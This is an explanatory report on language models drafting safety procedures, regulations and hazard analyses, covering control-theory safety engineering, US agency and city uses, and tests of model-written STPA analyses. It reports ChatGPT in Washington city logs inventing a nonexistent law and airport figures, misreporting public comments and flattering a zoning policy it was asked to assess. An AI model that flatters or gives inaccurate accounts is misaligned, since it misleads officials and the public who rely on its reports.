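# Language models drafting safety procedures, operating policies and regulations

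## How do written procedures and rules keep a dangerous process safe?

Safety procedures, operating policies and regulations are written rules that limit what people and machines may do around something dangerous, such as a chemical reactor, an airport or a town's water supply. Until recently, people wrote all of them, but companies, city governments and national agencies now also draft them with language models, AI systems that generate text by predicting what text is likely to come next. A rule stays in use after it is drafted, and everyone who follows it repeats any mistake it contains. The harm a mistake can do depends on the document's role in keeping the process safe.

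### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers long explained accidents as chains of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal gives way, and fragments hit a worker. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that this explanation misses accidents in which nothing breaks, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how the lander's unfolding legs set off false signals in very sensitive touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were normal when the legs deployed, but the written software requirements did not mention them.

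Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard, such as "the hatch must stay shut under pressure". Leveson and Thomas derive constraints by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". A controller is a person, organization or machine that acts on a process to keep it within limits. Every controller needs a process model, which is a picture of the state of the process and how it responds to actions. A thermostat's model holds little more than the current and target temperatures. An oil refinery manager's model needs to cover how well crews maintain the safety equipment, how well the workforce is trained and whether people follow the safety rules.

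Feedback keeps a controller's picture of the process up to date, and accidents often begin when that picture is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship out of port believing that its doors were closed, but they were open. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, a control-room signal showed only that power had reached a valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had moved. *Engineering a Safer World* sorts the resulting bad commands into four kinds: a controller gives an unsafe command, fails to give a necessary one, gives the right one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it too long.

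Controllers are arranged in layers, which Leveson calls a control structure, from the legislature and the regulator through company management down to the operator and the software. Instructions travel down the structure, mostly as documents, while incident reports, audits and sensor readings travel up. Leveson and Thomas stress that drawing such a structure does not assume that anyone obeys. A manager can issue unsafe instructions, or safe ones that the operators ignore, and without feedback the manager will not learn of either.

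### From a regulation to a valve

Requirements become more specific at each layer. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a certain level. The designers choose to cool the reactor with a condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever anyone adds catalyst. If they use software to control this, the requirement becomes that the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. This final rule does not mention temperature, so someone who edits it years later without the earlier documents cannot tell what it protects.

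Most of this translation happens in four kinds of document. A regulation is a rule that a public authority issues under law and that binds companies. It may prescribe a method in detail or set an objective and leave the method to the company. A policy is an organization's own general rule for its managers and staff. It sets out who is responsible for what, which standards apply and who may make exceptions.

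A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, and engineers use it to derive safety constraints. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson based on the control view. It looks for control actions that are unsafe in some context. A hazard analysis constrains the people who design the equipment and write the instructions, and a hazard it leaves out will probably be missing from every document based on it.

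A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written sequence of steps that staff must follow for a routine task. According to a description quoted in PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, an SOP usually contains its purpose, terminology, roles and step-by-step instructions. An SOP constrains the operator directly. In Leveson and Thomas's scheme, a human controller's operating procedures correspond to a machine's control algorithm, the part that makes decisions based on a model of the process.

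In an invented example, a regulation requires employers to protect workers from the release of pressure when they open a vessel. The company's policy forbids anyone to open equipment under pressure and requires each site to name one person who can grant exceptions. According to the hazard analysis for a particular reactor, the feed line can refill the vessel after the operator has vented it. The SOP gives the steps the operator must follow at the hatch, and an engineer may add a software setting that keeps the hatch locked while the pressure sensor reads above zero.

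Standards can take years to change, as *Engineering a Safer World* points out, so the lower layers often have to add to or modify the rules from above to fit equipment that the rule-makers had never seen. Much of what constrains an operator therefore comes from whoever wrote the local procedure.

### One clause and its parts

The SOP in the invented example contains this clause:

> The operator must isolate the feed valve and confirm zero pressure before opening the hatch. Only the shift supervisor may authorize an exception.

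It has six working parts, and a small change to any of them can defeat it.

| Part | Wording in the clause | Faulty wording | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "The operator" | "The feed valve must be isolated" | Two workers each assume that the other has done it |
| Binding word (how strongly the rule binds) | "must" | "should" | A crew behind schedule treats the step as advice and skips it without breaking a rule |
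| Action | "isolate the feed valve and confirm" | The isolation step is missing | The gauge reads zero, the feed keeps running, and pressure returns while the hatch is open |
| Condition | "before opening the hatch" | "when opening the hatch" | The operator discovers the pressure with the bolts already loose |
| Threshold | "zero pressure" | "a safe pressure" | Each operator picks a different number |
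| Exception | "Only the shift supervisor may authorize" | "The operator may authorize" | The person in a hurry waives their own check |

These faults fall under Leveson's kinds of bad command. Leaving out the isolation step means that nobody takes a necessary action, and writing "when" instead of "before" makes a check come too late. The missing actor has a close parallel in the loss of a Milstar military satellite, which went astray with its launcher because of a typing error on a data tape. Nobody was testing the software with the actual tape, and *Engineering a Safer World* records that each of the developers thought someone else was.

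The exception is the easiest part of the rule to damage without noticing. Deleting the word "only" still lets the supervisor authorize an exception, but no longer rules out anyone else doing so. Deleting the whole sentence makes the rule look stricter, but if a gauge fails on a night shift, the crew has to work out for itself who decides. The word "may" is also binding, and changing it to "must" would require the supervisor to approve every request.

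Even the intact clause does not specify which gauge to read, what to do if the pressure will not fall, or on what grounds the supervisor may agree to an exception. The instruction "Confirm zero pressure" also depends on a reliable reading. A gauge on a blocked line can read zero while the vessel is full, much as the valve signal at Three Mile Island showed power rather than the valve's position.

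### Work as written and work as done

People do not follow procedures mechanically. Safety researchers distinguish work as written, the task the procedure describes, from work as done, the task as people perform it. *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) measured the difference at one petrochemical company in the southern United States. Fourteen experienced operators wore hard-hat cameras while filling rail cars and trucks with chemicals. Three coders then compared 1,422 filmed steps from 40 procedures with the written text.

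The operators departed from the written procedure in 32.9% of the steps. They did about 15% of the steps out of order, did about 10% by a different method, and skipped or added about 8%. They completed every task successfully. All three coders initially agreed on only 75% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion, so the 32.9% figure is approximate.

Four other operators later explained why they worked as they did. One inspected the next car while the current one filled, to save time. Another went beyond the procedure by checking the bottom hatches before loading, because dirt there could contaminate the product. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that flexibility can improve safety, and that companies that punish every departure from procedure lose the chance to learn from the useful ones.

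The filming does not fully support that conclusion. Serious accidents are rare, so 40 successful fillings provide little evidence about them. A crew could repeatedly open a hatch before checking the pressure and come to harm only on the day the vessel is full. The operators also knew they were being filmed.

The same numbers, however, also weaken the common argument that accidents happen because workers disobey procedures. Ashraf and colleagues cite an analysis of US Chemical Safety Board reports in which procedural factors played a role in about 44% of serious chemical processing incidents. But "procedural factors" can include bad procedures as well as good ones that nobody followed. And if workers depart from the text in a third of all steps on ordinary days, investigators will find departures before most accidents, whether or not the departures contributed to them.

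The person drafting a rule needs to know which steps carry a safety constraint. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that a procedure should spell out the critical dependencies and leave the rest of the sequence to the worker's judgment. Most of the protection in the hatch clause comes from the order of its steps, which is probably not true of a paragraph about filling in the shift log. If a procedure gives both the same weight, the operator has to guess where the order matters. A procedure that no longer matches the equipment is worse. PTQ quotes an accident investigation which found that when companies do not update their procedures, workers "learn not to rely on procedures for accurate instructions."

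### What human drafters get wrong

Before language models existed, people wrote all of these documents, often badly. In 2014 a reactor exploded at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The operators were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the new catalyst pellets and produced gas faster than the relief devices could release it. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working nearby.

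In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) traces part of the cause to the start-up instructions. Operators without the necessary experience had written them, and no safety engineering expert had reviewed them. The instructions left out the nitrogen flow because both the designers and the operators assumed it was not critical. Everyone also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

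The layers above did not catch any of this. Dutch inspectors checked that the company had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks on their use. The company had a procedure, so it passed the check. But the people who wrote the procedure had a mistaken model of the process, and they passed their mistake on to operators who had no training in starting up the plant.

Fully qualified teams can miss hazards too. Leveson also reports on a fertilizer plant where such a team carried out a HAZOP, a long-established hazard analysis that works through possible deviations from normal operation. The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when one unit of the plant shut down, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson invented the rival method, STPA, so she has a stake in how HAZOP looks. But the team did its analysis before the plant started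 operating and the fire came afterwards, so the omission does not depend on her view of the two methods.

Human drafters also write too much. Safety researchers use the term safety clutter for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. *Safety clutter* (2026), by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, takes the term from a 2018 study by Rae and colleagues, who described three ways clutter builds up. Organizations duplicate an existing check, apply a rule outside the setting it was meant for (for example, office staff follow the protocol for high-risk field work), or specify a simple practice in so much detail that it becomes a burden. Rae and colleagues also noticed that incidents regularly prompt new safety tasks, while occasions to remove old ones are rare.

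Raheemy and colleagues looked for clutter in construction by holding three day-long focus groups with 29 safety professionals. One researcher also spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. One supervisor described a crew hearing about the same heat hazard in three meetings on one day, for one task. A safety coordinator said of documents still in circulation, "We have not touched this for quite a while." Most of the clutter consisted of particular features, such as a repeated form or an approval step, within activities that people otherwise thought worthwhile. The findings are evidence of how practitioners judge their own paperwork, and Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence. They propose a plausible mechanism, in which redundant forms take time away from dealing with the hazard and a hatch clause is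 easy to miss on page 30.

A fair comparison for a model's draft therefore includes the Moerdijk start-up instructions and the binder nobody has touched, as well as the careful work of a good engineer. Clutter could also get worse if models make drafting much easier, because adding a procedure would take less work while finding out which old ones are safe to remove would take about as much as it does now.

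### How a language model drafts

People draft with a language model in four main ways. In the simplest, a user types a request, such as "write a procedure for opening a reactor hatch", and the model writes from patterns it learned in training, with no information about the plant beyond what the prompt contains. A user can instead supply a template with headings and some fixed wording for the model to fill in. This makes the draft more likely to include every expected section, but the contents may still be wrong for the site. Software can also search documents such as equipment manuals, current regulations and earlier hazard analyses, and add the passages it finds to the prompt. The draft then depends heavily on whether the search found the current version of the right passage. Finally, a user can paste in an existing procedure and ask for a shorter, plainer or updated one. The model then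 has the site's own wording to work from, but it may generate the whole text afresh, which can change a "must" or an "only" that nobody asked it to change.

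## Who is using language models to draft rules and procedures?

Governments' use of language models is easier to trace than companies'. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that a 2022 law requires US federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use or plan to use. Journalists and campaign groups can also request internal documents from agencies and cities. Companies rarely have to tell the public how they wrote their operating procedures.

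The American records show officials using models for four tasks: summarizing public comments on proposed rules, writing first drafts, choosing existing rules to repeal, and revising existing texts. Several agencies openly use AI on public comments. There is much less evidence that models write federal regulations, and most of it comes from leaked documents and anonymous staff, although officials have made their boldest claims about this use.

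A US agency that wants to make a regulation normally publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice contains the proposed regulatory text, which will bind people if the agency adopts it, and a preamble that explains the agency's reasons. Anyone may then comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues a final rule. The final regulatory text goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, and a proposal can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026).

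### Summaries of public comments

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that agencies have for years used AI to analyse comments on proposed rules (GovExec, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Before that, he said, contractors photocopied the comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by category. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by topic and sentiment.

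A summary of public comments can affect a rule even though it contains none of the rule's wording. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a survey of 52 program offices by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Almost all of the offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules. For a safety rule, the useful comment may come from one person, such as a maintenance worker who warns that a feed line can refill a vented vessel. A summary that only counts supporters and opponents would omit that warning.

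A language model can misreport the opinions in public comments. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) obtained thousands of pages of chat logs from cities in Washington State through public records requests. In one exchange, an Everett staff member asked ChatGPT to identify the main themes in public comments on the city's draft development plan. ChatGPT put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported significant concern about the pace of development. The staff member read the 29 comments and found that their overall tone favoured more housing and higher density.

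This is a single case from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. But the staff member caught the mistake by reading every comment in the group, which nobody can do quickly with tens of thousands. An agency could instead read a random sample and compare it with the model's labels. That would reveal a general bias like the one in Everett, though it would probably miss the single warning about the feed line.

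In a pilot at the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Region 8 office, staff use generative AI to summarize comments and draft responses, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (National Law Review, 2026). The EPA does not class the pilot as high-impact because it says the output is not the "principal basis" for its decisions. That reasoning holds only if staff form their own view of the comments, which is difficult if they read the summary instead.

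The rest of the EPA's inventory shows that an agency can plan many more uses than it has deployed. The agency's AI strategy of October 2025 listed 18 current uses and proposed more, such as screening scientific studies for quality and summarizing the studies that companies submit with pesticide applications. The 2025 inventory, updated in April 2026, contains 82 items, but it appears to combine deployed uses with pilots, uses still in preparation and retired uses, so the increase may overstate growth. Many of the current uses are for scheduling, comparing documents or answering helpdesk questions.

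Only one of the EPA's deployed AI uses counts as high-impact, and it ranks hazardous waste producers for inspection. The agency also plans to have AI review documents, photos and videos for breaches of its lead paint rules, and later to have it draft enforcement actions. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers conclude that adoption is "much more aspirational than real." None of the uses they single out is drafting regulations.

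### The Department of Transportation's plan

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) showed more than 100 of its staff how they could write regulations with its version of Gemini, Google's language model. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported on the demonstration and on a January 2026 leadership meeting, using department records, meeting notes and interviews with six staffers. DOT's rules help prevent plane crashes, gas pipeline explosions and derailments of trains carrying toxic chemicals.

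One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing of regulations and that staff could do the rest. To demonstrate, he asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staffer remembered that it appeared to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

ProPublica mentions no measurement behind the 80% to 90% figure, which could mean different things depending on what the presenter was counting. A preamble can be far longer than the rule it explains, so a draft could contain most of a notice's expected words without any of the binding text. In that case, Gemini's draft for the hatch example would have several pages about the dangers of pressure but lack the clause that tells the operator what to do.

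The presenter also reportedly said that most of what goes into a preamble is "word salad". Some preambles are padded, but agencies also use them to record what a rule protects and why they chose a particular limit. Without that record, a later editor cannot tell what the rule is for, as with the reactor's valve rule. If a model writes a plausible reason that nobody at the agency had, it will mislead that editor.

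At the January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations. He said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the notes, he said the department wanted "good enough," not a perfect rule or even a very good one.

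Writing and revising a complex federal regulation can take months or years. Under Zerzan's timetable, the model would produce a draft in 20 minutes, leaving nearly all of the 30 days for human work. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the usual time goes into writing rather than working out what the rule should be. Zerzan does not address this in the reported remarks.

Several staffers objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that some rule writers have decades of experience. Three people present said the presenter showed little concern about invented text because staff would be there to catch it. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product." Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the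 rules. He had left in August 2025, before the plan existed, so he had no inside knowledge of how it worked.

Zerzan had called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them were sceptical of Zerzan's claim, which one called "very much a marketing thing."

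Critics have sometimes read too much into the story. Ascher argues that officials want models to take the leading role in making policy, and he cites a prediction that humans will end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions." But that prediction came from a cybersecurity and operations manager at the Federal Transit Administration, part of DOT, on a panel about the department's adoption of AI in general. Zerzan's reported words are stronger evidence for Ascher's concern, because they show a senior lawyer accepting lower quality in return for speed.

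The only specific regulation in ProPublica's account is a Federal Aviation Administration rule. A staffer briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft it, but the agency had not published it by January 2026. ProPublica did not report what the rule covers or how much of it the model wrote.

Since then, DOT officials have spoken publicly about less controversial uses. In July 2026, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was speeding up rulemaking. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of digesting the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract. Bradbury also cited internal figures showing that 80% of the department's staff were exploring AI uses. That percentage covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show how many people draft rules with a model.

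The US Department of Transportation's AI policy of the same month (2026) bases the amount of oversight on the frequency, persistence and impact of a use. A regulation can stay in force for decades and bind a whole industry, so a draft regulation should get close oversight under the policy.

Anil Chaudhry, a senior AI adviser at the department, says in MeriTalk's *DOT’s Chaudhry Says Trust Is Key to Scaling AI Across Government* that to decide when to trust a model's work, reviewers compare work by people with work by AI without knowing which is which. Once they cannot tell the two apart, he said, the department can expand the use. He was speaking about AI at work generally. The method would be a poor test of a safety rule, because reviewers might not be able to tell two drafts apart if both read well, even if one lacks a necessary step.

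### Choosing which rules to repeal

While DOT planned to have a model write new rules, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation associated with Elon Musk, wanted one to help remove old ones. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that, according to the presentation, the tool had found that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". Agencies were to use the tool to finish their own deletion lists by September 1, each in under four weeks. The presentation also promised, according to ProPublica, that "Writing is automated" and that the program would draft all the submission documents needed for repeal, which attorneys would then edit.

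DOGE presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the process, drawing on documents that the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained. The tool would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Attorneys would review the recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision.

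Under the instructions, staff had to treat the proposed eliminations as the default and explain any disagreement in a spreadsheet. This made it easier to accept a deletion than to reject one, since a tired reviewer could accept it by leaving a cell blank. The instructions also aimed to remove provisions that imposed unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress had legislated. Regulations usually add details that statutes leave out, such as valve positions, so a model could easily misclassify necessary detail as excess.

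DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. As part of that calculation, its presentation estimated that staff needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments and that the tool would reduce this to 2.4 hours. If 36 hours is the total working time, staff would spend about 1.3 seconds on each comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour estimate was "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department wanted out quickly.

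The drop from 36 hours to 2.4 is a saving of 93%. DOGE's plan for all federal regulations was also supposed to save 93% of "Man Hours", according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The match may be a coincidence. The percentage compares one estimate with another, and a more realistic baseline would not make the model's review more accurate.

The sources differ on how much DOGE's tool was used. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem write in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that DOGE had used SweetREX, which runs mainly on Gemini, to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and had reportedly used it to write all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A source familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's press office did not answer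 questions about it.

### Policies and plans in city halls

The Washington State chat logs are more direct evidence than a presentation or an official's recollection because they contain the actual requests made to ChatGPT. Sanford asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations and focused on Bellingham and Everett because they responded fastest and most fully. Nearly every department in both cities appears in the logs. Most requests to ChatGPT were routine, such as fixing spreadsheets or softening the tone of an email, but some concerned policies and plans.

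An Everett police officer asked ChatGPT for a complete first draft of a social media policy for a crime analyst who was not a sworn officer. The draft referred to a state law that does not exist. Another staff member used the model as an adviser, uploading a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asking which policy questions the city should consider.

Planners in both cities used ChatGPT to revise parts of their comprehensive plans, the long documents that guide future development. A Bellingham planner asked how to update sections, especially the figures, and ChatGPT invented passenger numbers for the local airport. In Everett, it repeatedly miscalculated the share of residents in each racial group who struggled with housing costs, even after a staff member told it that accuracy came first. The staff member noticed the errors. The city council later approved updates that included large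 paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published plan.

That outcome supports the mayors' argument that staff check what the model produces. But chat logs are more likely to reveal mistakes that staff noticed and complained about than mistakes they missed. The city records also show a model praising the policies it was supposed to assess. When a staff member asked about the effects of a proposed zoning policy in a low-income neighbourhood, ChatGPT called the policy "thoughtfully designed".

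Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, distinguishes AI-generated text, which a model produces from a prompt "out of thin air", from AI-assisted text, which starts from existing documents or undergoes substantial human changes. The distinction is useful but does not measure risk, since ChatGPT made things up in both the police officer's AI-generated policy and the AI-assisted comprehensive plan.

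### Why nobody can count the drafts

In July 2024, Everett told its staff to label AI-generated material that the city released for public policy decisions. Sanford found several later examples without labels, and none of the records he reviewed from any city disclosed the use of AI. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said that labels would probably become unnecessary as AI spread. She had used ChatGPT without logging in, so those conversations were not saved and the city could not include them in its response to the records request.

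Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, writes that federal agencies also use AI to write regulations without acknowledging it in specific rulemakings (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). She says the public has never known much about who writes a regulation, because agencies do not usually name the staff involved or reveal whether an outside interest supplied the language.

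The inventories help only a little. HUD's does not list SweetREX, and an entry such as "summarize public comments" does not identify the rules involved. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education to find out how far it used AI in rulemaking, which a label on the document would have disclosed. Skerry reports that the group suspected the department of using AI to review and answer public comments.

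### The case for drafting with a model

Supporters of the 20-minute draft want faster rules, and there is a serious argument for speed. While an agency spends years writing a rule, the old one stays in force, even if everyone involved knows it no longer fits the equipment. Outdated procedures also stay in use when nobody has time to revise them. If a model can produce a usable revision in an afternoon, engineers could correct instructions they would otherwise leave alone.

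The most concrete reason city officials give for using AI is a shortage of staff. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, says that state law limits property tax increases to 1% and that her communications team turned to AI after losing staff. The federal shortage is partly deliberate. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an administration that is cutting its workforce while trying to rescind many regulations, and using AI to do more work with fewer people. DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, including more than 100 attorneys. These losses make AI drafting more attractive, but they also remove people who could spot errors in the drafts.

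The argument that language models make prose clearer is easier to accept. Bellingham's communications director, Melissa Morin, says city staff use ChatGPT to make technical language more readable, and Franklin says "Wordsmithing isn't everybody's strength." Workers who understand an instruction are more likely to follow it correctly. But a rewrite can also change a binding word, so an expert has to compare the new version with the old.

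Broughel doubts that more capacity will produce better rules. He argues that officials' incentives shape their decisions more than the quality of their information does, so AI may give agencies better-looking justifications for choices they would have made anyway. Skerry disputes the promised savings. A reviewer has to verify every item the model relied on and look for what it left out, which she thinks would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. She offers no measurements, and Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. DOGE's figures cover the time saved on drafting and review but not the time it takes to find the model's mistakes.

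## How accurate and complete are model-drafted hazard analyses and procedures in tests?

A model's draft can contain false statements and omit things it should include. Researchers measure these faults separately because a draft can do well on one and badly on the other. Hazard analyses suit this kind of measurement because they consist largely of lists, and an expert can judge each entry.

### Precision and recall

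Suppose a system has 40 real hazards, and a model lists 50 items, of which 30 are real. Precision is the share of listed items that are real, or 30 out of 50 (60%). Recall is the share of real hazards that appear on the list, or 30 out of 40 (75%).

A reviewer who knows the system can delete the 20 false items, which raises precision to 100%. Recall stays at 75%, because the reviewer would have to think of the 10 missing hazards unaided. Yet the edited list is more convincing, because every remaining entry is correct.

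Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a grader only has to check the hazards the model listed. Measuring recall requires knowing how many hazards exist, and nobody knows that for a real plant. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that before a system enters use, nobody can verify that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years after the design decisions, and companies rarely share incident records because they fear liability.

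Researchers measure completeness by checking how much of a reference list, usually an earlier analysis by human experts, the model reproduces. This method can't detect when the model misses something that the list also omits.

### The four steps of STPA

Several of the tests use STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method. An analyst works through four steps, shown here for the reactor hatch:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured worker, and the hazard is an open hatch on a vessel under pressure.
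2. Model the control structure. The analyst draws the supervisor, the operator, the feed valve, the hatch and the pressure gauge, with the instructions and feedback that pass between them.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. The analyst checks each action against Leveson's four kinds of bad command (unsafe, missing, mistimed, or wrong in duration). One result is that the operator opens the hatch while the feed line is refilling the vessel.
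4. Find the causal scenarios. The analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about. The operator might open the hatch because a gauge on a blocked line reads zero.

Steps 3 and 4 of STPA produce most of the paperwork. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios. They therefore left steps 1 and 2 to engineers and gave steps 3 and 4 to a model.

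Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, also used models for steps 3 and 4. They judged the models effective at working systematically through a checklist of ways an action can go wrong, such as coming late or in the wrong order. They based this judgment on a worked example and did not grade the output on a large scale.

A model that starts at step 3 has an easier task than an analyst who starts from scratch. If the engineers' diagram leaves out the feed line, nothing in the diagram would prompt the model to cover what happens when that line refills the vessel. An analysis can therefore score well on steps 3 and 4 and still have a serious gap.

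### The first experiments

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3. In the simplest version, a controller switches on a heating element and a thermometer reports the temperature. The harder versions add valves and a heat exchanger. They described each system to ChatGPT, named the dangerous event (such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C) and asked 78 yes-or-no questions in total about what could cause it. They then graded every word of the answers themselves.

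Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. About 35% of the words were both correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose with the system's complexity, from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% and 36% for the two more complex systems.

Later papers describe this experiment very differently depending on which number they use. Siddique cites the 64%, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues write that less than half of the output was correct. An answer counted towards the 64% if a single word in it was useful, although the useful part was never shorter than 23 words.

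When Diemert and Weber asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water, ChatGPT correctly answered no but gave the wrong reason. It stated that the valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, although cold water entering the tank cools it. An analyst who accepted that explanation might overlook the danger of closing the same valve while the heater is on. Diemert and Weber found that even faulty explanations made them think harder and notice things, but this benefit depends on an expert reading closely.

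The experiment did not test whether ChatGPT could find hazards, because the description ended with "There are no more dangerous events." In trial runs without that sentence, ChatGPT had suggested other events, such as the water in the tank freezing. Those suggestions would have complicated the grading, but they might have been the most valuable part of the answer in a real analysis.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring recall by comparing the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in two published analyses by human experts. One analysis covered automatic emergency braking in cars, and the other a system that adjusts customers' electricity use when supply is tight. ChatGPT either did the whole analysis from one request, answered a series of prompts from experts who did not examine its earlier answers,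 or worked with experts who analysed each answer before asking the next question.

ChatGPT's answer to a single request included some unsafe control actions that the published lists lacked but missed some that they contained. Both step-by-step methods covered everything on the published lists and added more. The method in which experts analysed each answer did best but took the most time and skill.

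Qi and colleagues got their best result from experts working with ChatGPT, and they compared it with a list that other experts had written without it. That comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion that with careful design ChatGPT "may outperform human experts." The published lists were also short. The emergency braking paper listed four unsafe control actions for the command to apply the brakes, so covering all four and adding a fifth was not a demanding test.

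The same study describes ChatGPT's results as "more conservative and less comprehensive", but this compares different prompts, not ChatGPT and people. For each of 38 control actions in the electricity system, the researchers asked for unsafe control actions in three ways: with a plain question, with general instructions about role and task, and with a template built from STPA's own categories. The STPA template produced on average 1.5 fewer correct items than the general instructions, a difference that only just reached statistical significance, but the share of its items that were correct was about six percentage points higher. Someone who looked only at the error rate would therefore have preferred the template, even though it probably missed more of the unsafe control actions.

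Qi and colleagues found no significant change when they gave ChatGPT a more complex diagram, whereas Diemert and Weber saw the share of errors triple. The two results may be compatible, because Qi and colleagues had only five control actions in their simplest group, which was enough to detect only a large difference, and they counted correct items rather than incorrect words.

### STPA with newer models

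By 2025 models could take both diagrams and text as input. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 causal scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA marked 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. They marked 49 of the causal scenarios (98%) as correct and useful and none as incorrect.

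The 98% figure is much weaker than it looks. The prompt listed the hazards in the handbook's chapter, some of which illustrate systems quite different from wheel brakes. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned such hazards, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful in the wheel brake analysis.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these entries by arguing that a causal scenario can lead to a hazard without involving a particular unsafe control action. That is true in STPA, but a satellite is still irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. They also define an incorrect scenario as one that is unrelated to the system or its environment, which seems to cover the satellite. If the 22 don't count as useful, only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were.

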